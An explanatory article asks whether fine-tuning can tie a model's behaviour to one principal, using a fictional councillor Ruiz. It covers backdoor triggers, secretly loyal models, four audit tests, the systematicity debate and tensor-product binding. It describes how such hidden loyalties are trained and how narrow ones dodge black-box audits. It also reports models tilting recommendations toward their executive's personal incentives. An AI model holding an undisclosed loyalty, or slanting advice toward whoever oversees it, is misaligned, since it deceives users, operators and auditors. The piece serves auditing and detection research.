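# Can fine-tuning bind a behaviour to one specific principal?

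## What it would mean to bind a behaviour to one principal

Developers can fine-tune a large language model to behave differently when a particular person or organisation, the principal, plays a part in the conversation. For example, a law firm might want its assistant to take a client's side, or a researcher might train a model to favour one politician to find out whether auditors can tell. Describing such a behaviour from outside ("it favours Ruiz") is much easier than knowing what the model has learned. The model may have learned a behaviour tied to that principal in a particular role, or a looser one that also appears with similar people, on related topics, or when the principal is doing the opposite of what the training examples showed.

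A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network stores what it learns in its weights, which are matrices of numbers. Fine-tuning is a further and usually much shorter round of training on chosen examples, and it changes those numbers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, writes the change to a matrix as ΔW = W − W_ref, where W is the matrix after fine-tuning and W_ref is the same matrix before it. Whatever fine-tuning stored about a principal therefore lies somewhere in these differences. But the differences are unlabelled numbers, and most of them concern the ordinary task, so researchers more often study what the model does.

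Researchers can also look at what happens inside the model as it reads. Text passes through a stack of layers, and at each word position, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which the next layer uses as input. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, the hidden states change with every input. A model can act on the fact that a certain person proposed a certain budget only if that fact affects the hidden states while the model reads.

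A conditional behaviour is one that a model shows only when its input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone has hidden in the model. Khilar's example is a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In some of the training examples, a short phrase precedes the question and the model agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model almost always agrees when the phrase is present, while its accuracy on questions without the phrase is unchanged at about 88 per cent. The model's ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so anyone trying to find it by testing has to guess it.

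A trigger can be a meaning or a person as well as a fixed phrase. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers made of particular tokens from semantic triggers, which produce the behaviour whenever the input has a certain meaning. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to respond to one speaker's natural voice, and the best of these models raised few false alarms for other speakers.

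Here, a principal is any person, office or organisation whose involvement a trained behaviour depends on, or whose interests it serves, whether or not anyone has disclosed this. This is broader than the innocent, everyday sense used in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), where the principal is the party that an AI agent represents among other people and should stay loyal to when a counterparty pushes back. Such an arrangement can be entirely open.

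### Councillor Ruiz's budget

In a fictional town council, Ruiz and Chen belong to one party and Okafor to another. Someone fine-tunes a model to speak well of a budget when Ruiz proposes it, by putting the benefits first and recommending a vote in favour. When Chen or Okafor proposes the budget, or when Ruiz opposes it, the model should give the same balanced summary it would have given before fine-tuning. If the training examples are a few hundred favourable summaries of budgets that Ruiz proposed, at least four different behaviours would fit them perfectly.

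The model may have learned a *category association*, in which the behaviour depends on a kind of principal. It might favour anyone in Ruiz's party, or any councillor, and Ruiz was just the member who appeared in the examples. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a more harmful case, in which an attacker trains a model to favour Kim Jong Un but gets one that supports authoritarian regimes in general.

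An *identity association* ties the behaviour to a specific person's presence in a text, regardless of what else the text says. The model gives the praise when a text about a budget mentions Ruiz, even if the text reports that Ruiz tried to vote the budget down.

Under a *role-filler condition*, the behaviour depends on one particular principal filling one particular role. A role is a position in a structure, such as proposer, opponent or beneficiary, and a filler is whoever occupies it. The trainer wanted this kind of condition, with the model giving the praise when Ruiz is the proposer but not when Ruiz is the opponent.

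The last possibility is a *goal with a replaceable principal*. The model has learned "advance the interests of x", with x currently set to Ruiz, and it praises the budget because praise serves that goal in this situation. The research organisation Forethought is most worried about hidden goals of this kind; the example in its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* begins "advance person X's interests". There is some evidence that models have a goal like this, with the principal left open, without any special training. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes models that report to a chief executive and can see a document linking the executive's bonus to an operating income target. Their recommendations tilted towards the executive's personal incentives, even though they had no instruction to favour anyone and were explicitly told to be objective. In that experiment x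 is "whoever I report to", and the prompt specifies who that is. Whether fine-tuning can fix x to one named person is a separate question.

The trainer can narrow the possibilities with contrast examples, in which one part of the condition is missing and the model behaves as it ordinarily would. A balanced summary of a budget from Chen counts against the category association, and a balanced summary of a budget that Ruiz opposes counts against the identity association. Neither is conclusive. A model could learn "this party, except Chen", so a good test uses councillors who did not appear in training. A replaceable goal can also fit the contrast examples if it is limited to advancing the interests of x when x is the proposer.

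### Why "Ruiz and a budget" is not a binding

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with fruit. Suppose a network represents a scene as a list of its features. A red apple beside a green pear and a green apple beside a red pear both give the list red, green, apple, pear. Binding means keeping the information about which colour goes with which fruit, which can't be recovered from the list.

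Councillors pose the same problem. Compare "Ruiz proposes a budget and Okafor opposes it" with "Okafor proposes a budget and Ruiz opposes it". Suppose the model has stored the condition "Ruiz is mentioned and a budget is discussed". Write [Ruiz] for a number that is 1 if the name occurs in the text and 0 if it does not, and likewise for other words. The condition is then

[Ruiz] × [budget] = 1,

and both sentences satisfy it. Making it stricter does not help, because [Ruiz] × [budget] × [proposes] is also 1 for both. Conditions of this type are conjunctions of presences: they require several things to occur together and are indifferent to how those things relate. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes an existing attack along these lines, which spreads several keys over different parts of a prompt and takes effect only when all of them occur. Extra keys make it less likely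 that the behaviour appears by accident. They do not by themselves add any information about who did what.

A careless tester can also mistake a conjunction for a binding. "Ruiz opposes the budget" does not contain the word "proposes", so a model that only checked for words would respond correctly, and the tester might conclude that it had learned the role. Using pairs of sentences with the same words rules this out, but a model could still rely on word order, since "Ruiz proposes" occurs in only one of the two sentences above. A careful tester therefore varies the grammar as well ("The budget that Okafor opposes comes from Ruiz"). A role-filler condition needs a representation that distinguishes Ruiz as proposer from Ruiz as opponent across all such rewordings. The classic way to construct one is with tensor products, which multiply a vector for the role by a vector for the filler.

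### Four tests

The simplest test is to swap the principal. The tester gives the model budgets from Chen, Okafor and unfamiliar councillors, and counts how often the praise appears. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use the term principal selectivity for the share of wrong-principal cases in which the behaviour stays off. If the model praises 20 of 100 budgets from other councillors, its principal selectivity is 80 per cent. The tester should also run the same 100 prompts on the model from before fine-tuning, because ordinary models praise some budgets too. If the fine-tuned model praises these budgets more often than the original did, the excess is leakage, meaning that the trained behaviour appears where its condition does not hold. High selectivity is good evidence against a category association, but it does not separate the other three hypotheses,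 because they all predict it.

Swapping the roles while keeping the words is a more informative test, because the three possibilities lead to different outputs. If Okafor proposes the budget and Ruiz opposes it, a model with an identity association still praises the budget, while a model with a role-filler condition writes a balanced summary. A model with an unrestrained goal of serving Ruiz's interests should criticise the budget, because Ruiz now wants it to fail.

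Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether models' hidden states reflect the roles in a sentence. They took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared each with a passive version that kept the roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that reversed them ("the author saved the lawyer"). In the four models they examined, the overall similarity between hidden states followed grammatical form and did not reflect whether the roles were the same or reversed, whereas people's ratings of the same pairs did. They also found little sign of the roles in any subset of the hidden units. However, some attention heads, which carry information between word positions, captured the roles robustly regardless of grammatical form.

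So the information is available in these models, but it only weakly influences the hidden state as a whole. That gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to tie the behaviour to Ruiz's presence before it ties it to Ruiz's role, since Ruiz's arrival in a text may alter the hidden states much more than Ruiz's changing sides does. This evidence is limited, because Denning and colleagues did no fine-tuning and their models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon) are small and old by 2026 standards.

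A third test replaces the name with a description, to find out whether the behaviour depends on the person or on the spelling of the name. Neither the identity association nor the role-filler condition covers this distinction. If the model has learned from other texts that Ruiz represents the harbour ward, the tester can write "the councillor for the harbour ward proposes a budget". When the behaviour doesn't appear, it may depend on the letters R-u-i-z, or the model may have failed to work out who represents the harbour ward, so the tester should separately ask the model who does. The tester should also try a description of Chen, because if that produces the behaviour equally well, the model may be responding to the party.

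The most demanding test reassigns the principal. The tester fine-tunes the model again on a few examples that show only part of the behaviour, putting the benefits first when Okafor proposes a budget. The tester then checks whether the model also recommends voting in favour of Okafor's budgets. It should do so if it has a goal with x set to Ruiz and the new examples reset x to Okafor. If it has a role-filler condition instead, there is no x to reset, and it should learn a second, smaller rule alongside the first.

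This last inference is less secure than the others. Fine-tuning can weaken earlier behaviour, so Ruiz losing the praise shows little. The two parts of the behaviour might also move together because the model learned them as one unit, "promote this proposal", without representing anyone's interests. Stronger evidence would come from a situation that neither round of training covered, such as Okafor opposing a budget from Ruiz. If the model now criticised Ruiz's budget, that would be hard to explain without attributing something like a goal to it.

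| What the model stored | Swap the principal | Same words, roles swapped (Okafor proposes, Ruiz opposes) | Description in place of the name | Reassign to Okafor with a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category association (Ruiz's party) | Praise for Chen, none for Okafor | Praise continues if the party's presence is enough | Praise for anyone whose description suggests the party | Praise may spread to Okafor's whole party |
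| Identity association | No praise | Praise continues | Praise if the link is to the person, none if it is to the name | Praise wherever Okafor appears; the untrained parts do not follow |
| Role-filler condition | No praise | Balanced summary | As above, and only if the person described is the proposer | Praise for Okafor's proposals; the untrained parts do not follow |
| Goal with a replaceable principal | No praise, unless the budget helps Ruiz | Balanced or critical summary | Praise, if the model works out who is meant | The whole behaviour moves to Okafor |

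A condition can combine a category with a role, as in "any member of Ruiz's party, as proposer". A model with that condition would fail the first test and pass the second. Real models may also fall between the rows, giving strong praise to Ruiz as proposer, some to Ruiz as opponent and a little to Chen.

### Secret loyalties, and what an auditor has to guess

If the council's website announced that its model favours Ruiz's budgets, residents could discount what the model told them. The serious worry is that a model's makers won't disclose such a preference. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor, or principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The summary in Forethought's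 *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which excludes a bias that a model picks up by accident.

Kwon and colleagues place such loyalties on two axes. Breadth of activation runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model's continuous assessment of whether its situation offers an opening. Breadth of action runs from one pre-specified act to whatever the model judges will serve the principal. An undisclosed Ruiz model would sit near the narrow end of both, since it responds to one kind of event in more or less one way. Forethought's worst case sits at the broad end of both, since the model pursues its principal's interests all the time, without needing a password, and uses everything it understands about its situation.

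The axes measure how widely a loyalty operates, which is not quite the same as what it depends on. A category association can look broad in activation because it is imprecise, so the model also praises Chen and every other member of the party. A replaceable goal can look equally broad because the model recognises many ways to help Ruiz. An auditor who saw only the breadth could confuse the two, even though the first model has no conception of Ruiz's interests.

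Leakage helps auditors. If the loyalty extends to Ruiz's whole party, an auditor who has never heard of Ruiz can find that something is wrong by testing any member. An auditor looking for a loyalty to Ruiz alone has to test that name. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if all the technical insiders at the leading laboratories are included, and considers either number small enough to test one by one. Kwon and colleagues likewise regard the specific principal as a useful starting point for defenders. *How much should we worry* also doubts that loyalties will spill over to a whole category in practice, though Lamerton and Roger's politician model was near-perfectly selective only when its training included contrast examples.

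Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor has to test every candidate principal with every candidate condition, and that each combination needs its own batch of test conversations, for instance 20. With 40 conditions, for example, 25 principals would require 20,000 conversations, and 2,000 principals would require 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities, and suggest that auditors rank the candidates by how plausible the threat is.

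The size of the search depends on which of the four things the model has stored. An auditor could expose a category association by testing one or two members of each party. To find an identity association, the auditor must test every name, but only alongside the right topic. For a role-filler condition, the auditor must also put each name in the right role. A thousand conversations with Ruiz in the wrong role, such as opposing budgets, would reveal nothing. A replaceable goal might show up in any situation where Ruiz has something to gain, which gives the auditor more chances to detect it, although a capable model could also choose when to act on it.

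Reading the weights might spare the auditor some guessing. Khilar recovered a token of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, using only the weight differences and without running the suspect model. If the method carried over to the Ruiz model, it could recover at most the name. The auditor would then know whom to test, but would still have to find out whether the behaviour depends on Ruiz being present or being the proposer, because "proposer" is a relation and need not correspond to any single token.

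## The systematicity debate: Fodor and Pylyshyn against the connectionists

Whether a neural network can represent a relation such as "proposer" is an old question in cognitive science. In the 1980s a group of researchers, the connectionists, modelled the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. Today's language models descend from these networks. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that such a network could not explain a basic feature of human thought, which they called systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

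1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This pattern is too general to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts consist of reusable parts in a definite arrangement, the pattern follows.
4. If thoughts are nodes in a network of associations, the pattern does not follow, unless the network merely serves as the hardware for a system that does have such parts.
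5. At the level of thought, therefore, the mind is not a connectionist network.

### Phrase books and reusable parts

To show what an unsystematic mind would be like, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. A mind with such gaps would be "punctate", a collection of unrelated abilities, and they thought that such minds do not occur even among animals. They were prepared to bet that any animal that can learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

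Reusable parts would explain why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Both sentences combine the same noun phrases and transitive verb under the same rule. Each part must mean about the same thing in both sentences. Idioms are an exception for this reason, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts have parts as sentences do, and that mental processes operate on those parts. This is the "classical" view of the mind, and the system of structured thoughts is called a language of thought.

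In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, a node might be labelled "John loves Mary", but only the researchers read the label. No part of the node stands for John, so the network could have this node without having one for "Mary loves John".

A better option for connectionists was to give the network features that combine a person with a role. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". For the fictional council, features such as Ruiz-proposer, Ruiz-opponent and budget-proposed would distinguish Ruiz proposing a budget from Ruiz opposing one, which a bare list of names and topics cannot do.

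The trouble starts when a text contains two events. "Ruiz proposes the budget and Okafor proposes the road plan" and "Okafor proposes the budget and Ruiz proposes the road plan" both produce the set

{Ruiz-proposer, Okafor-proposer, budget-proposed, road-plan-proposed}.

A model trained to praise the budget whenever it finds Ruiz-proposer together with budget-proposed would now praise Okafor's budget. Finer features such as Ruiz-proposer-of-the-budget would fix this case, but the network would then need one for every combination. With 20 councillors, 3 roles and 50 measures, that makes 3,000 features, where a system with reusable parts needs 73. Fodor and Pylyshyn estimate that a whole language would need about as many features as it has sentences. The features are also unconnected. In the network, Ruiz-proposer is no closer to Ruiz-opponent than to any other feature, so learning about one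 provides no basis for generalising to the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic, since it can imitate the circuits of a computer running a program that manipulates symbols. But on the classical view, the program would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the program runs.

### What the connectionists answered

Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity needed an explanation and tried to provide one, using tensor products to build vectors that represent a structured thought without any classical symbols. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that these vectors have no real constituents. They argued that anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John", whereas in Smolensky's network the vector for John can be calculated from the whole but need not be active anywhere, so it can't cause anything. Fodor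 still maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that the solution did not work.

Aydede argued in *Language of Thought* (1997) that both sides were disagreeing about the wrong thing. In his view, a system has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial structure and its operations are sensitive to that structure, and whether the parts appear explicitly is an implementation detail. It seems right to judge a fine-tuned model in the same way, by whether its behaviour depends on who proposed the budget. Its behaviour could depend on this even if no separable part of the hidden state represents Ruiz.

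*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) reports a test of whether a network can use structure that it stores only implicitly. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into a code of 13 numbers and to reconstruct them. There were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. Another network then learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart without unpacking the words. After training on 75 pairs, it gave the correct passive for all 50 of the active sentences it had not been trained on, and it did equally well in the other direction. A network that had only memorised its 75 pairs should have done no better than chance on the other 50.

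The result is real but modest, because the compressing network had been trained on all 250 sentences and, since the 75 pairs were drawn at random, every name had almost certainly appeared in every position it could occupy. Chalmers concedes that people can form a passive without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

Chalmers also has a purely logical objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network can implement a classical system, and such a network obviously has structured representations. But their argument against networks makes no exception for it, so if the argument worked, it would rule out something everyone accepts. Chalmers traces the mistake to their treating a pattern of activity over many units as if it were a single unit spread out. When each concept has one fixed unit, "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" switch on the same units, but a pattern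 can vary with the role, so that John the lover and John the loved affect the rest of the network differently.

Fodor and McLaughlin replied that they had never denied that someone could build a systematic network, but wanted to know why minds *have* to be systematic. They argued that the same architecture would also let a designer build a network that can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He said connectionists needed to explain why systematic minds develop under ordinary conditions, and admitted that they could not yet do so.

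The demand for necessity was a problem for the classical side too. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa considered a computer that works with the symbols John, Mary, loves and a few others, and concluded that having such parts does not guarantee systematicity. A programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, grant this but point out that the programmer has to do extra work, such as adding a rule that only certain names may come first. Without it, the symbolic system is systematic by default. That is a reasonable defence of the classical view as the better explanation of human minds. But because such a rule can be added, nobody can tell from a system's architecture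 alone whether it treats two names alike.

### Is thought really that systematic?

Other critics rejected the claim that language and thought are systematic. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, collects pairs of similar words that can't replace each other. We can say "show Martha the book" but not "describe Martha the book", and "stow his gear" but not "put his gear". Thought may not be systematic either. Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but not the large sphere inside the small box. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux* (2009), defended the claim that thought is systematic against such doubts.

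Most of Johnson's examples concern verbs and other words with grammatical quirks. They do little to weaken the limited claim about Ruiz and Chen, that a reader who understands one councillor proposing a budget understands the other doing so. But his more general complaint also applies here, that a claim that things can trade places is empty until someone specifies which things belong to the same kind. Principals can be people, offices or companies, and a company can benefit from a council budget without being able to vote on it. If a tester puts a company in the role of voter and gets an odd answer, that answer is not evidence about binding.

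### From thought experiments to benchmarks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several standards that Robert Hadley proposed in the 1990s to make clearer what counts as success in this dispute. A weakly systematic network can process new sequences of familiar words. A strongly systematic one can also recognise "Mary loves John" when Mary has never been the subject of a training sentence. By the strong standard, a network whose training data mentioned Chen only as an opponent of budgets should still correctly interpret a report that Chen has proposed one.

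In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned such questions into a benchmark called SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into actions, such as "jump around left" into four jumps to the left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a follow-up from the same year in which networks correctly interpreted "jump around right" although the phrase had never appeared in their training. The same networks did very badly on commands that were longer, or even shorter, than those they had trained on.

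Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, tested directly whether networks could track who filled which role. The networks read short stories set in a coffee shop, with a subject, a friend, a poet and other roles, and then had to name whoever had filled a given role. Each word was a random list of 50 numbers, so the networks could not use its meaning as a clue, and some tests used fillers they had never seen. Guessing would succeed about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Networks with an additional memory for temporary links learned the task with unfamiliar fillers, but other types of network did not. Even the successful networks needed sufficiently diverse training examples, and they failed when the structure of the stories changed too much.

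Lake and Baroni returned to the subject in *Nature* in 2023 and said they had met the 1988 challenge. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on many miniature languages instead of one. Each language had four words for coloured discs and three for operations on the discs, such as repeating them or changing their order. A single input contained a few worked examples and a new phrase to translate, so the network had to learn each language without any change to its weights. In the test languages, one colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, and the network had to use it in a new role to translate the phrase. People did the same task with no special training.

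Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best-performing version of this network on more phrases from the same languages. It was perfect on 51 of 100 randomly generated phrases and got 25 wrong every time. One phrase had the form "x surround y after z thrice". The network could handle it when the held-out word filled all three places, but when a familiar word took the place of x, it gave the intended answer only 46 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent if the order of the examples varied. Accuracy also depended on which colour was held out. With the examples in a fixed order, it was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow. The network had learned to repeat a disc two to eight times, as in its training, but could not learn to repeat it nine times or just once. When the researchers retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn rules of that length.

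This is strong evidence against the claim made for that small, single-task network, but much weaker evidence about language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 reached 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

Recent assessments of neural networks in general are divided. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that they still lack human-like systematic compositionality. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) credits networks trained in Lake and Baroni's way with more human-like abilities to infer and combine rules, and adds that human-like behaviour is often not fully systematic. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) argues that distinguishing four senses of "systematicity" removes its supposed conflict with connectionism, although a "hard" version of the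 challenge remains. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises that the 1988 argument concerned how a system represents things, which good test scores do not settle.

### Being able to represent Chen and favouring Ruiz

Systematicity concerns what a mind can think, and it puts no limit on how lopsided that mind's preferences or recommendations can be. A resident may understand "Ruiz proposes a budget" and "Chen proposes a budget" equally well and still trust only Ruiz. Goodale and Mascarenhas make a similar point about people: someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may react differently to sentences about Bill while still being fully able to understand them. A model that favours Ruiz is therefore no counterexample to systematicity, because a perfectly systematic model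 could also be loyal to Ruiz.

The example of the picture-choosing animals suggests a more exact version of the distinction, in which the ability to *acquire* a preference should be symmetrical. A model that can learn to favour budgets that Ruiz proposes and Okafor opposes should learn about as easily to favour budgets that Okafor proposes and Ruiz opposes. A researcher could check this by fine-tuning two copies of one model, one for each preference, on matching examples and comparing how quickly and how selectively each copy learns. Invented names would be best, since a model may have read far more about one real politician than about another.

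Part of the 1988 paper seems to conflict with separating capacities from dispositions in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that inference is systematic too. In their view, anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also do so when the sentence mentions Susan as well, because a single mental operation handles all premises of that form. "Ruiz proposes the budget" and "Chen proposes the budget" also share a form, so a model that concludes "the budget deserves support" from only one of them might appear to have the kind of gap that systematic minds lack.

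A classical system can support Ruiz's proposals without supporting Chen's, because the form of a sentence about a proposal does not imply that the proposal deserves support. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as "Ruiz's proposals deserve support", and the system can hold this premise about Ruiz and nothing similar about Chen without reasoning badly. If fine-tuning stores something that works like a premise, it ought to combine with the model's other knowledge. The behaviour should then persist when a description of Ruiz replaces the name, even if no training example contained that description.

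A purely associative network with only one unit for each concept cannot keep Ruiz's proposals apart from Ruiz's objections, but a network that also has a Ruiz-proposer unit can do so easily, and so can a plain list. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a language with only four sentences, for which a list of all four is probably the most efficient mechanism. The classical objection to lists is that they can contain any assortment of abilities, but a backdoor needs only one. A mechanism that recognised a single arrangement of names and roles, and was useless for everything else, could be highly selective. A model may therefore pass the role-swapping test without any general grasp of roles, and texts with two proposals are a harder test.

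Systematicity also doesn't determine how far a behaviour will spread. A model with separate, reusable representations of proposers and measures can represent the rule "praise the budget if Ruiz proposes it", but also "praise the budget if anyone proposes it". Favourable examples about Ruiz fit both rules, and the second is simpler. A systematic learner might therefore spread the behaviour to other proposers more than a crude learner that stays close to the wording it was trained on. The systematic learner would need contrast examples to rule out the general rule.

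Lake and Baroni's network was worse at handling yellow in a new role, though nobody had trained it to disfavour that colour. A model that praises Ruiz's budgets and not Chen's might likewise be losing track of what Chen did. The tester can also check for this by asking the model who proposed the budget in each text. If the answers are equally accurate for both councillors, the difference lies in what the model does with the information. If they are much less accurate for Chen, some of the apparent selectivity is confusion, and it may disappear when the tester tries a name that the model handles better.

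## Tensor products: binding as multiplication

A hidden state is a list of numbers, so a network that keeps track of who proposed a budget has to do so using arithmetic. Smolensky worked out one way to do this in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method is simple enough to try by hand, and it shows how a network could record perfectly who did what and still have a trained behaviour that treats Chen almost like Ruiz.

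### Why addition loses the roles

Suppose a network uses two numbers for each councillor and two for each role. Real networks use hundreds or thousands, but two are enough to show the method:

- Ruiz = (1, 0)
- Chen = (0.8, 0.6)
- proposer = (1, 0)
- opponent = (0.5, 0.866)

Each of these vectors has length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. It is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors for Ruiz and Chen have a dot product of 0.8, perhaps because the two belong to the same party, and the vectors for the two roles have a dot product of 0.5.

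The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for everything in it. Much research on the insides of language models assumes that hidden states are sums of this kind, with one vector for each concept. But such a sum, like a plain list of features, doesn't record who does what to whom. It gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

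Including the roles in the sum does not help. "Ruiz proposes, Chen opposes" becomes

Ruiz + proposer + Chen + opponent = (3.3, 1.47),

and "Chen proposes, Ruiz opposes" has the same four terms and the same total.

### Multiplying each filler by its role

Smolensky's solution is to multiply each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product of two vectors, written with the sign ⊗, contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. For two plain vectors it is the same as the outer product in matrix algebra, and the result is a table of numbers. Chen ⊗ opponent, for instance, has 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.866 in its top row and 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.866 in its bottom row. The representation of a whole sentence is the sum of these tables, one for each filler-role pair:

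sentence = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz ⊗ proposer | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Chen ⊗ opponent | 0.40, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.52 |
| **Sum: Ruiz proposes, Chen opposes** | 1.40, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.52 |
| Chen ⊗ proposer | 0.80, 0 | 0.60, 0 |
| Ruiz ⊗ opponent | 0.50, 0.87 | 0, 0 |
| **Sum: Chen proposes, Ruiz opposes** | 1.30, 0.87 | 0.60, 0 |

The two sentences now have different representations. To recover the proposer, the network has to undo the multiplication, which Smolensky calls unbinding. This requires a *dual* vector for the role, one whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role in use. For the proposer it is (1, −0.577). Taking its dot product with each row of the first sentence gives 1.40 − 0.40 = 1 and 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, which is (1, 0), or Ruiz. The same calculation on the reversed sentence gives (0.8, 0.6), or Chen, and in both cases the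 other councillor's vector cancels out completely.

As a shortcut, a network might use the proposer vector itself instead of its dual. For the first sentence this gives (1.4, 0.3), which is Ruiz plus half of Chen. Smolensky calls the unwanted Chen component an intrusion, and its size depends on how similar the two roles are. If the role vectors were at right angles, there would be no intrusion, because each would be its own dual.

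Smolensky proves that unbinding with dual vectors is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors made of two numbers therefore allow only two fully separate roles. If a network has more roles than that, the bindings gradually begin to interfere with one another.

Each role must have only one filler, which is a problem when a text contains two proposals. "Ruiz proposes the budget and Okafor proposes the road plan" puts two councillors in the proposer role, so unbinding returns the sum of their vectors, which doesn't show who proposed which measure. Features such as Ruiz-proposer failed for the same reason. Smolensky describes this problem for pairs of letters and solves it with more specific roles, which are themselves products. The network can bind Ruiz to "proposer of the budget"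 as Ruiz ⊗ (proposer ⊗ budget), and Okafor to "proposer of the road plan" in the same way. It can build every such combination from one vector for each councillor, role and measure.

The drawback of tensor products is their size. With 100 numbers each for the councillor, role and measure, a three-way product has a million. Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991, compress the tensor product to the length of one of the original vectors, but this adds some noise to unbinding. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major schemes in this family are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear transformation.

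If every councillor and role had a unit of its own, the tensor product would reduce to the unconnected features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Overlapping vectors avoid this. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) lists the ability to generalise across similar fillers and across similar roles as an advantage of the method. This is a problem for someone who wants a behaviour to apply to Ruiz alone, because the network could extend it to similar councillors.

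### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky constructed these representations by hand and doubted that the networks of the time could learn to represent language for themselves. Today's networks can, and McCoy and colleagues (the group includes Smolensky) investigated whether they have arrived at something like tensor products without anyone designing them in. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's hidden states with the equation

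hidden state ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains. A fitting procedure then finds the filler and role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b that bring the equation closest to the real hidden states. W can resize, stretch and rotate the result, so the tensor structure may not be visible in the raw numbers. To test the fit, they replace the network's own hidden state with the one from the equation and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

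They began with ten copies of a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, substitution gave the right output for at least 99.98 per cent of test lists in every copy. When all letters had the same role, so that the equation recorded only which letters were present, substitution worked poorly. But this role-free equation worked well for networks that sort letters into alphabetical order. The original order is irrelevant to that task, and those networks had apparently not kept it. The Ruiz model already represents roles before fine-tuning, but if every training example has Ruiz as the proposer, it can fit the examples without using those roles.

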